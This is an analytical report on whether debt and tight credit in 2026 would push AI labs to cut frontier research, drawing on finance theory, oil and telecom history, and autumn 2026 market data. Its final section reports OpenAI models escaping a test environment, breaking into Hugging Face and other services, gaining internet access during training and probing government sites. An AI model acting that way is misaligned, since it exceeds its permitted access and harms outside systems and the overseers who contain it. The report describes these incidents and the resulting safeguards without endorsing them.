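Now suppose the project's cost of 20 is rent on chips the lab has already leased, and the 100 it owes includes this rent. The owners can't save the 20 by canceling the research. If the only additional cost is 2 for staff, they go ahead, because they spend 2 and receive 5. Debt overhang therefore has little effect on research that uses compute already under contract, as long as the lab can pay its rent.

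That condition matters more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it needed new money to keep paying for the computing capacity it already had. If investors refused, both its rent payments and its research would stop. Anthropic's operations, by contrast, were bringing in cash.

Timing can also force a cut. Marsh and Rodziewicz, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, point out that debt payments reduce the income available for investment. A lab may have rent due this quarter and research that will pay off next year. If it can rent the chips to another company for 25 now, it may have to do so, even though using them for research would bring in 35 later. This is called crowding out, and it can happen even if the owners would gladly fund the research.

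Existing leases also cover only limited growth. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) assumes that the compute in a frontier training run grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a lab that uses 20 percent of its current capacity for its largest run this year would need 50 percent next year and 125 percent the year after. More efficient training methods would delay the shortfall, but a lab that signed no new contracts would probably run out of capacity within a few models.

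The cost of a frontier run rises more slowly than the compute it uses because hardware gets cheaper. In Matsuoka's main case, the cost of a given amount of computation falls by 25 percent a year, so the cost of a frontier run grows by a factor of 2.5 × 0.75, or about 1.9, each year. A run that costs $1.5 billion in 2026 would then cost about $18 billion in 2030. If a memory shortage limits the annual fall to 10 percent, the 2030 run would cost $38 billion.

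Labs have already contracted for some of that growth. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030, so it could train several more generations of models on capacity it has already agreed to pay for. A lab that contracts for capacity a year or two at a time would need its investors' approval much sooner.

### Debt as a restraint on managers

In Myers's theory, debt can lead owners to refuse research that is worth doing. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, thought that debt could also stop wasteful spending. He argued that managers like their companies to grow because growth gives them more power, higher pay and more promotions to hand out. They are most tempted to overspend when they have free cash flow, the cash left after funding every project expected to earn more than its cost of capital.

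For example, a company has 50 of free cash flow, and its managers want to spend it on research that will return 30. If the company owes lenders 50 that year, the managers have to hand it over, and the company avoids wasting 20. The managers could instead promise to pay the 50 to shareholders as dividends, but they could break that promise. If the company doesn't pay its lenders, they can take it to bankruptcy court.

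Jensen's main evidence came from oil exploration, which somewhat resembles research. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had combined cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept spending heavily on exploration and development even though, by the estimates Jensen cites, they got reserves worth only 60 to 90 cents for each dollar spent. An oil company's share price tended to fall when it announced more exploration. After a wave of takeovers and restructurings left the companies with heavy debt, they cut exploration spending.

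In these cases, the companies borrowed money to pay it out to shareholders, which left managers with less to spend. AI companies and their suppliers mostly borrow to buy chips and buildings, which gives managers more to work with at first. Debt restrains them later, when rent and interest fall due. Jensen also wrote that debt matters less as a restraint for fast-growing companies with highly profitable projects and no free cash flow, because they have to keep asking investors for money anyway. OpenAI is growing fast and has no free cash flow, though its projects may not prove profitable. Jensen's argument that debt restrains managers applies better to a hyperscaler with large profits from older businesses.

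It is also not clear that frontier research wastes shareholders' money. Jensen mentions that increases in research spending at industrial companies, unlike increases in spending on oil exploration, generally raised their share prices.

### Forecasts that the money will run out

In spring 2025, some people expected that labs would have to shift from frontier research to profitable products within 12 to 18 months, particularly if the stock market fell. By the end of that period, in autumn 2026, Anthropic had made its first operating profit, but it did so by increasing its revenue very quickly while still spending more on research than on serving customers.

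In March 2026, Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* described a "math problem" in which companies were investing trillions of dollars with only tens of billions in revenue. He cited estimates that the industry needed annual revenue of $650 billion (J.P. Morgan) or $2 trillion (Bain) to justify the planned spending. OpenAI expected to use more cash than it brought in until 2030, and Anthropic expected a small profit in 2029 at the earliest. Ramzanali wrote that if investors lost confidence, hyperscalers would stop building data centers, dismiss workers and pause spending on research and development. He wanted Congress to be ready to fund AI research that companies abandoned.

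Anthropic made a profit about three years before the date Ramzanali cited, though it then had a small operating loss. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $27 billion, or $108 billion a year at that rate. That is only a sixth of J.P. Morgan's figure of $650 billion, although other companies earn money from AI too. The improvement makes Ramzanali's scenario less likely but doesn't refute it, because he gave no date for a crash.

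Matsuoka's forecast, from July 2026, is easier to test. He calculated that planned data centers would pay for themselves only if prices for the best models held up and customers' use of AI, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), roughly doubled every year for four years. More efficient models make the data centers harder to pay for, because token use must grow faster to fill them. Installed capacity is due to grow about 2.6-fold by 2029. If each token needs 30 percent less memory traffic every year, token use must about double every year for three years to fill that capacity. Token use would then grow eightfold, but the load on the hardware would grow by only 8 × 0.343, or about 2.7 times. If efficiency improves by only 15 percent a year, growth of about 60 percent a year in token use is enough.

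Doubling every year means growing by about 19 percent a quarter. Both labs' revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, and since Anthropic had cut its prices, its token use probably grew faster than its revenue. Demand at these two labs was therefore growing much faster than Matsuoka required. But he argued that customers had begun to economize on tokens that spring, and he wanted two more quarters of data before judging how much growth would slow. He gave a 25 percent chance to a crash in which AI becomes a cheap commodity. Even without a crash, he expected frontier models to become a luxury product, paid for by the minority of customers who really need them.

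Schneier and Sanders made a more general case in August 2026 in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argued that frontier models are expensive and lose their value within months, so labs have very little time to earn the money back, and investors may decide that the companies can't produce a growing return. They admitted that the timing was unclear. Three months later, Anthropic's share sale showed that the market had not yet rejected Anthropic. Supporters of the lock-in account also cite how quickly models lose value, but to explain why labs have to keep training.

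A loss of funding might end frontier research at some labs but not all. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) saw signs of a bubble in the valuations of private companies that develop large models, but found that the biggest publicly traded suppliers of AI infrastructure had high margins and real revenue. If investors turned against the independent labs, Google could continue its research, and its rivals' best researchers might be available to hire.

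So far, people who forecast a shortfall have mostly underestimated revenue. They have also tended to assume that a lab short of money would cut frontier research, when it could first cut marketing, free services or staff. Other industries offer some evidence of what indebted companies cut first.

### Oil producers after the 2014 price fall

Oil companies borrowed heavily while prices were high, and then US crude fell from about $110 a barrel in mid-2014 to $29 in January 2016. A producer in trouble has to decide how much to pump from the wells it has and how much to spend on drilling new ones. Pumping roughly corresponds to serving customers with existing models, and drilling to frontier research.

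*Oil and debt* (2015), by Domanski and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, describes the first months of the slump. The oil and gas industry's debt had grown from about $1 trillion in 2006 to $2.5 trillion in 2014. Smaller US producers, including many shale companies, had almost doubled their debt relative to their assets and were investing far more than their oil sales brought in. After the price fell, many companies announced that they would cut capital spending by 30 or even 50 percent. The number of rigs drilling for shale oil dropped sharply, but production remained strong.

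Economists at the BIS suspected that companies were concentrating on their most productive wells to raise cash for their lenders. They were right to call many of their findings tentative. A well costs a lot to drill and little to run, so a company with no debt would also keep pumping for a while. And because they worked mostly with industry totals, they could not separate the effect of debt from that of cheap oil.

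According to Lips (2017), in *Leverage and the Oil Industry*, Lehn and Zhu (2016) compared companies with different amounts of debt from 2011 to 2015 and found that the most indebted ones cut investment while increasing production from their existing investments. Under the forced-retreat account, indebted labs would similarly do less research and more serving. Lips reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

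Li and Wang's later study, *Caught in a Debt Trap*, estimates the size of the effect on output. They followed 272 North American oil companies from 2009 to 2016. They measured the debt each company had due within a year, relative to its sales, at the end of 2013, before anyone expected the price to fall. Then they compared how output changed after 2014 at companies with more and less of this debt. A company one standard deviation higher on this measure increased its output by about 14 percent more. If a typical company pumped 10 million barrels a year, a similar company with that much more debt coming due would have pumped about 11.4 million. The effect was stronger at companies with little cash.

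Li and Wang checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before 2014. But a company with large bills in 2013 may have been in the middle of a drilling program, and its new wells would have raised output later anyway. Li and Wang also review a 2018 paper in which Lips found that debt had no immediate effect on production but might reduce it in later quarters. A delayed fall would make sense if indebted companies had drilled fewer wells.

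Debt can also hurry projects that are nearly finished. Gilje and colleagues studied 69 companies that used fracking and found the heavily indebted ones completed wells early, even when waiting for a better price would have earned more. They did this most just before renegotiating their loans, when a finished well would count as collateral. A lab might similarly rush out a nearly trained model before a funding round and cancel the model planned to follow it. Someone who saw only the release would think debt was speeding up the race.

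Lenders contributed to the cuts. Sengupta, Marsh and Rodziewicz (2017), in *Do Adverse Oil Price Shocks Change Loan Contract Terms for Energy Firms?*, found that after mid-2014 banks shifted their lending toward safer borrowers and charged more to companies close to exploration and production. Rigsby (2020) reviews studies in which companies reduced capital spending after breaching a loan covenant. But the investors who pay for a lab's chips often have no loan contract with the lab, so they may have no covenant to enforce.

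The oil industry has cut back in this way before. Reiss describes how producers cut exploration and development in 1986, as revenues fell and debt burdens grew. In a more recent downturn, according to the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), shale companies cut capital spending to its lowest level since the fracking boom began. They took in $1.8 billion more cash than they spent that year, after overspending by $158 billion since 2010. IEEFA warned that such low investment would hurt their growth. A lab that became profitable by ending research would have the same problem.

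The pattern also appears outside oil. Albuquerque (2021), in *Corporate debt booms, financial constraints, and the investment nexus*, used data on US companies from 1985 to 2019 and found that financially vulnerable companies permanently cut investment after a rapid buildup of debt. Together with the earlier studies of research at indebted firms, this makes a fairly strong case that heavy debt usually lowers investment. The evidence that it raises output is weaker and comes mostly from oil.

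### Supermarkets, factories and telecom networks

AI labs watch each other closely, whereas an oil producer barely notices any one rival. Supermarkets are a better comparison in this respect because a few chains compete for the same shoppers. In the 1980s, investors bought several chains with borrowed money, which the chains then had to repay. Chevalier (1995), in *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition*, found that when a chain announced such a buyout, the market value of its local rivals tended to rise. Chains were also more likely to open and expand stores in cities where many existing stores belonged to chains that had gone through buyouts. Investors and competitors apparently expected the indebted chains to compete less aggressively.

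Chevalier's *Do LBO Supermarkets Charge More?* (1995), the supermarket study mentioned earlier, found that where a few rivals with little debt dominated, prices fell and indebted chains tended to leave the market. This suggests that a lab could be forced out even if its lenders are patient. Google could cut prices for long enough to use up an indebted rival's cash, and that rival would have to cover the shortfall from its research budget or somewhere else.

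Kovenock and Phillips's *Capital Structure and Product Market Behavior* (1995), the study of plant closures mentioned earlier, found that manufacturers with more debt also tended to cut back. In a separate study, Phillips (1995) compared four industries whose leading companies had sharply increased their debt. More debt was associated with lower output in fiberglass, tractor-trailers and polyethylene, but higher output in gypsum.

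The telecom build-out that ended in 2001 looks more like the AI one, because companies borrowed to build networks well ahead of demand. Leach, Moyen and Yang (2006) found signs that debt made telecom companies more aggressive, as Brander and Lewis would expect. But investors eventually stopped funding them. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Lucent, an equipment maker that had lent money to its own customers, cut staff and research, even though it owned Bell Labs.

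The collapse spread far beyond companies with large debts. Ramzanali notes that the Nasdaq index fell 80 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. By mid-2003, about 4,800 of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies founded during the boom had disappeared. The telecom case suggests that the lock-in and forced-retreat accounts could both be right, at different times. Debt may push companies to expand while lenders are willing to lend, then make them cut back much harder once lenders change their minds.

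### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

Cutting research would be easier for a lab than cutting drilling would be for an oil company. A lab can usually switch its research chips to serving customers within weeks or months and earn money from them, whereas an oil company can't use a drilling rig to pump oil. The lab could also reverse the cut more easily if its finances improved.

On the other hand, oil companies facing weak prices cut drilling because each new well needed fresh cash, while a lab that stops training still owes rent on its chips. In Amodei's example, weak demand from customers left such a lab with more compute for research. A lab with long leases and weak demand might not cut research until the leases ran out.

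The products differ even more, because oil from an old well sells for the same price as oil from a new one, while a lab's existing model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better one. Cutting research therefore threatens the revenue the lab needs to pay its debts, and lenders who understand this may prefer that the lab cut almost anything else first.

Growth also makes cutbacks hard to recognize. The oil industry was already large in 2014, so companies that cut spending by 40 percent drilled much less than the year before. If a lab planned to increase its research compute to 2.5 times its current level and then cut that target by 40 percent, its research compute would still grow by half.

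## What labs did when lenders pulled back in autumn 2026

Between June and September 2026, corporate borrowing for AI fell by almost 80 percent. By mid-October, bond investors thought one of the largest neoclouds would probably default. The pullback was a first, brief test of the forced-retreat account. If labs depend on lenders as closely as that account assumes, it might have affected the models they released, the capacity they ordered or the money they could raise.

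### From June's record to September's slump

Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and $23 billion in September. Mills (2026) credits these figures to the Financial Times in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, and they match those in a Morgan Stanley note that 高 describes in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. Mills also writes that a third of AI capital spending now comes from debt, but supports this with a link to an article about a Goldman Sachs forecast for 2027.

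Investors had started to lose interest before borrowing fell. In July, *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reported that demand for hyperscalers' bonds was plunging just as the companies were selling more of them. On September 22, *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (Reuters, 2026) reported that buyers were cautious about the bonds of highly rated AI companies but bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial firms.

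Morgan Stanley's analysts still called September a pause rather than a retreat, and they did not think capital had run short. They pointed out that the six largest borrowers had already sold about $254 billion of bonds that year, mostly in the first half. New data centers were also having trouble with permits, power and local politics. Interest rates had risen so sharply, with ten-year US Treasury bonds yielding more than 5 percent, that some developers might have to renegotiate their terms. Morgan Stanley helps companies sell bonds, so it had some reason to read the slowdown hopefully.

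There is good evidence for the construction delays. Parekh cites a count of at least 47 large data center projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35 percent of the planned US projects were credible. A developer with no permit or grid connection has little reason to borrow yet, so total borrowing would fall even if lenders were willing to lend. But lenders also become more cautious when projects run late, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from developers and how much from lenders.

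The mix of borrowers in September partly supports Morgan Stanley's view. Companies with weak credit raised about $14 billion that month, or 60 percent of the total, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank alone raised about $10 billion. Amazon sold £4.25 billion of bonds in Britain, but no highly rated company sold an AI-related bond in the US market. Most of the safest borrowers stayed away, probably because they had enough money already or disliked the rates on offer. If lenders had simply become afraid of risk, the riskiest borrowers should have disappeared first.

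### What lenders demanded from weaker borrowers

Prices and loan terms are better evidence of lenders' fear than the amount borrowed. In October, the yield on one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds rose above 15 percent. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer would earn at the current price if the company made every payment, so it rises when the price falls. A bond paying 9 percent interest with five years left yields 15 percent when its price drops to about 80 cents on the dollar.

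Parekh cites a New York Times report that investors were pricing in a more than 60 percent chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations. A rough calculation gives a similar number. If Treasury bonds yield 5 percent, CoreWeave's bond yields 15 percent, and a default would cost the bondholder 60 cents on the dollar, then the extra 10 cents a year per dollar offsets the expected loss when the chance of default is about one in six each year. At that rate, CoreWeave's chance of going five years without a default is (5/6)⁵, or about 40 percent, so its chance of defaulting is about 60 percent. Investors also want to be paid for bearing risk, so they probably thought default was less likely than this.

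CoreWeave leases data centers for 15 years or more but rents the capacity to customers for shorter periods, so it still owes rent if they leave. Its chief executive called the sell-off in its shares irrational, and they recovered some of their losses after Jensen Huang, the head of its chip supplier Nvidia, defended the company.

The higher yield did not immediately raise the 7 percent that CoreWeave pays on most of its debt. Rike and Buchanan attribute that lower rate to its customers' top credit ratings. Lenders wanted more than twice as much interest when they had to rely on CoreWeave itself rather than on those customers' contracts. The higher rate would make CoreWeave's next data centers more expensive to finance. The research firm Gartner, cited by Mills, expects more than 80 percent of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030.

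Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI, was a larger and more established borrower in trouble. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Oracle had negative cash flow of $23.7 billion in its latest fiscal year, nearly $130 billion of debt and $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Peck (2026) reported in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* that worry about that debt returned in late September.

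Banks had lent about $18 billion for Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico, and planned to sell much of the debt to other investors. That month dealers quoted the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 商傳媒's *AI債務市場急凍* (2026). If the banks had sold all the debt at 90 cents, they would have lost about $1.8 billion. The article attributes the discount to construction delays, Oracle's growing debts and uncertainty about the site's power supply. S&P had already cut Oracle's credit rating in July to BBB-, the lowest investment grade.

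A bank that can't sell its old loans has less room for new ones, and may turn away even a borrower it trusts because it doesn't want too much of its money in one industry. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed in October that his bank was tightening credit. Ma (2026) reported in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* that a lending executive at a large European bank had told Bloomberg the bank was near its limit on lending to technology, media and telecom companies.

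Smaller developers had to accept worse terms even when a famous company was behind the project. In September, CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. In October, Volta was seeking $5 billion of debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway. In *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) took the deal's high interest rates and a provision about credit ratings as signs that lenders were nervous.

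Some builders also had trouble selling shares. Firmus, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, shelved a public offering that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. SB Energy, which is mostly owned by SoftBank, also put its offering on hold. SB Energy has not yet completed a data center, and it needs $174 billion to deliver on contracts worth $430 billion, most of them with OpenAI. If it can't raise the money, OpenAI will lose capacity it was counting on, even if every lender is still willing to deal with OpenAI itself.

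### Borrowing recovered by November

By late November, companies had issued $80 billion of AI-related debt that month, about three and a half times September's total. Only June had been higher, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), which puts the total for the year at $599 billion. Morgan Stanley counted $466 billion through September. Subtracting that and November's $80 billion from the year's total leaves about $53 billion for October.

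The October figure is uncertain because the two counts differ. Morgan Stanley's total for 2025 is $216 billion, while 金融界's is $226 billion, about 5 percent higher. If 金融界's count was also 5 percent higher for the first nine months of 2026, October's total drops to about $31 billion, which is still more than September's. The Federal Reserve, which defines AI-related debt differently, counted more than $680 billion by October, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

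Morgan Stanley had predicted a fourth-quarter recovery, so the return of borrowers supports its view that September was a lull. But they may have come back partly because they had accepted higher borrowing costs. At the end of October, *AI争夺资本* (董静, 2026) reported yields of up to 7.2 percent on investment-grade bonds for US data center projects. The cost of insuring against a default by Meta or Oracle had also risen sharply after the CoreWeave sell-off.

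Borrowing had already picked up again when the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) appeared on November 26. The report warned that AI companies' heavy borrowing was making the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies.

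EconoTimes adds that the Bank put hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including off-balance-sheet commitments. The Bank also said that weaker borrowers faced higher refinancing costs. The BIS had warned before the autumn that disappointing returns could cause "a sudden pullback in financing" and leave companies along the supply chain unable to service their debts. Events in September were much milder than that, since hyperscalers kept spending.

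### Who could still raise money

Large companies raised or sought enormous sums that autumn, though not all of them got what they wanted:

| Company | Amount | Form | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $40 billion | Debt | Completed |
| Microsoft | $25 billion | Debt | Completed |
| Meta | $95 billion | Shares | Announced |
| Oracle | $20 billion | Shares and bonds | Announced |
| Anthropic | $79 billion | Shares | Completed |
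| OpenAI | $20 billion, cut from $30 billion | Private funding round | About $11 billion committed before the cut |

Most of these figures come from Ma's article of November 2. It also reports that a handful of hyperscalers expected to invest $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. They were planning to increase their spending by at least a quarter, even though their share prices fell when investors heard the plans. Morgan Stanley thought the strongest of them cared little about higher interest rates, because they had more cash than debt and expected good returns.

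But even hyperscalers were no longer paying for all their investment out of their own income. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest spent $556.9 billion on capital investment and brought in $542.9 billion from operations, according to Xinhua's *美国AI巨头债务激增背后的经济隐忧* (2026). *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that in the third quarter, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion.

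Alphabet's shortfall slightly weakens the rivalry account's claim that Google could keep training models without lenders. Google probably still could by building fewer data centers for its cloud customers, a tradeoff it could previously avoid.

Meta responded to the shortage of capital by hurrying to raise money, at least while funds were still available. S&P had cut Meta's credit outlook to negative, citing negative cash flow and uncertain spending plans. A committee at Meta concluded that the company should raise money "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". This response differs from the forced-retreat account, in which scarce capital should make companies spend less.

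OpenAI felt the pressure more directly than any other frontier lab. Its fundraising target fell from $30 billion to $20 billion. At the rate of its third-quarter operating loss, $30 billion would have lasted about eight months and $20 billion would last between five and six, so OpenAI will probably have to go back to investors sooner. Because the investors were buying shares rather than lending, the cut is better evidence about confidence in OpenAI than about debt.

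Anthropic raised $79 billion by selling shares during the worst week for technology stocks in more than six years. The Nasdaq 100 fell 10.4 percent, which Xinhua attributes to worries about profits and the cost of AI borrowing. One of the commenters behind the joint-halt argument had reasoned that if all labs ran out of money at once, none could overtake the others by continuing to spend. In autumn 2026 money became scarcer for everyone, but much more so for OpenAI than for Anthropic. A shortage of capital may therefore change the labs' relative positions in a way that an agreed halt would not.

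### Models, compute and contracts

The three best-known frontier labs all released new models within about ten days in November. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed in the middle of the month. On November 18, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted as its fourth model in seven weeks.

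These releases are weak evidence about the effect of tighter credit, because labs had paid for most of the work earlier. If a model takes six months to train and test, a lab that released one in November started in May, shortly before AI borrowing reached its record. The lab would have ordered the chips even earlier. A busy November is therefore consistent with all of the accounts, including forced retreat. Models released in the second half of 2027 will be better evidence.

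OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, not because of the slump in AI borrowing at the time.

Spending on compute responds to tighter credit faster than model releases do. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose 77 percent between the second and third quarters, while AI borrowing fell every month. Some of this spending was on short-term capacity, which a lab can decide to buy within weeks, so it is better evidence that Anthropic wasn't retreating than a model release would be. But Anthropic's revenue also grew by nearly half, and it may have needed much of the capacity to serve customers.

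Anthropic also kept making long-term commitments. In late October, a couple of weeks after the CoreWeave sell-off, Broadcom announced the $63 billion vehicle that will lease chips to Anthropic. The deal fits the lock-in account, since a lab with large fixed bills was taking on more. It fits the rivalry account equally well, because a lab with fast-growing sales and strong competitors would want the chips anyway.

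Anthropic could still lose capacity if a supplier is late. Its $45 billion agreement with the neocloud Nscale lets it withdraw if a large project in West Virginia is delayed. According to Parekh, Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips online in August and planned to have almost 500,000. If Anthropic withdrew, it might appear to be cutting back because of debt, though the cause would be slow construction.

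Microsoft may already have made a similar decision. The Telegraph reported in October that Microsoft had pulled out as the main customer of Nscale's first British data center, where the grid was not expected to supply power until the 2030s. Nscale said its relationship with Microsoft was unchanged.

Lenders' complaints offer little support for the lock-in account, in which lenders want labs to keep producing better models. The bankers struggling to sell the Oracle loans had more ordinary problems with the building, its power supply and the borrower's other debts. Perhaps they assumed that OpenAI would keep training. A few difficult months in the bond market didn't test that assumption, though a halt in training would.

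If a lab did cut research in October or November, outsiders might not know until 2027, when companies publish their fourth-quarter accounts. Even then, the accounts might not show whether the lab had reduced its training budget or moved chips to serving customers.

### How Epoch AI's conclusion held up

In August, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, as long as established suppliers were willing to bear some of the risk. It also expected later deals to become larger and cheaper if the first ones performed well.

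The deals did get larger. Broadcom's October vehicle is 1.8 times the size of the June deal and was announced after the months when lenders were most nervous. Bank of America's analysts, whom Ma cites, also thought there was still plenty of capital for investment-grade companies and for projects with a supplier's backstop.

It is less clear that borrowing got cheaper. Lenders on the largest part of the June deal accepted 5.75 percent, while some investment-grade project bonds were yielding 7.2 percent by late October and Volta's debt was expensive too. The bonds and Volta's debt pay for buildings that may be finished late, whereas the June loans pay for chips that earn rent soon after they arrive, so the tighter market doesn't explain the whole gap. The interest rate on the $63 billion vehicle would be a fairer comparison.

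Money was the limit if more of it would have produced more computing capacity. Suppose a developer has grid power for 60 megawatts and enough loans to build 100. Another billion dollars would add no capacity until the developer gets more power. If it has loans for only 40 megawatts, money is the limit. Nscale's British site resembles the first case. The neocloud Nebius is closer to the second, since its chief executive said it had raised perhaps 20 percent of the roughly $250 billion it needed for 5 gigawatts.

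Epoch AI's conclusion held up for Anthropic, but it should not be extended to neoclouds. OpenAI's smaller funding round also makes the conclusion doubtful for labs that are losing money quickly. It hasn't been tested for long, either. If a data center takes 18 months to build, one that failed to get a loan in September 2026 would have opened in March 2028, so any compute shortage caused by the autumn's tight credit would start to appear around then.

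By the end of November some financiers were less confident than Epoch AI had been. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) suggested that credit may determine how fast AI develops. Brill manages investment-grade bonds at Invesco, so he knows the market well but may also overrate its importance. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI. Tan has reason to say this, since he wants investors to finance more chips. But his warning is more troubling than Brill's because Anthropic's largest chip deals depend on Broadcom's support, and each new one adds to what Broadcom might owe if AI companies got into trouble together.

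## What happened to labs that paused or left the frontier

OpenAI stopped part of its frontier training twice in 2026, without waiting for other labs to do the same. It was losing more than a dollar for every dollar it earned, so if debt made even a short stop unaffordable, it should have had more trouble stopping than most labs. SpaceX's AI unit instead began renting computing capacity to Anthropic, a competitor, that year. Several smaller companies had given up frontier training in 2024.

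### OpenAI's pause in August

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers, and of four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed the rest of the work piece by piece, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

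On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The policy commits OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Labs use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, after the model has learned from huge amounts of text. OpenAI did not announce a halt to that earlier training.

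OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks over safety concerns, the first time it had paused any development for that reason. After the two weeks, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many experiments on Astra stayed on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

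OpenAI wrote that tighter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that cost is permanent, because monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the model use it covers. For every $1 billion OpenAI spends running models in monitored research, it needs about $200 million more to monitor them. A lab that slows down this way still needs at least as many chips, though it gets less research out of them.

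Astra still reached customers about a month after OpenAI warned about it. By September 11, customers were using it so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

### The second pause, in September

On September 20 a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. In response, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its latest models and any internal use of them with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer API ran as usual. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model on task, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

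This pause lasted between six and eleven days, depending on which account of its start is right. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, gives the dates as September 20 to October 1. But OpenAI announced the pause only on September 25, and an Associated Press report carried by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, places the decision on that day, a few hours after the company disclosed other incidents. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

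While training was stopped, OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and "didn't quite meet the bar" for unauthorized behavior (full statement in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The same day, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

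When OpenAI resumed training, it no longer gave training runs live internet access. By November it had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and it required one review before staff could use a research model and another before release. OpenAI had not fixed every vulnerability before restarting. In late October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new ones in its internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI may have rushed to restart, though outside testers would probably find vulnerabilities in almost any system this complicated.

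### Who decided, and whether money played a part

OpenAI announced both pauses as company decisions. Lenders have no formal role in how it sets safeguards or stops training runs. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Teams on duty can also stop a single training run. If monitoring flags a likely serious breach, they are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

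OpenAI gave only safety and security reasons, and none of the reports on the pauses attributes them to lenders, investors or compute contracts. This is limited evidence that money played no part, because a company short of money would prefer to give a more respectable reason for stopping. OpenAI was also under political pressure. Its policy is voluntary, but Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that European law requires frontier labs to have one. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington.

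A financial motive still doesn't fit the facts very well. Pausing a training run for two weeks saves little money if the lab has already contracted for the chips. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that OpenAI's July presentation to investors raised February's compute target by more than 40 percent. A company looking for an excuse to retreat probably wouldn't have told investors, just before the first pause, that it needed more compute.

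The closest connection to investors is OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026. Sam Altman announced this about a week before the September incident and said that safety concerns made it a bad time. In *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO*, Hetzscholdt (2026) suspects that mounting losses, high computing costs and nervous investors mattered too. Even if these pressures helped delay the share sale, they may not have contributed to the training pauses. But the delay may have made it easier to pause, since OpenAI didn't have to explain an interruption in training to thousands of new shareholders.

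### What a short stop cost OpenAI

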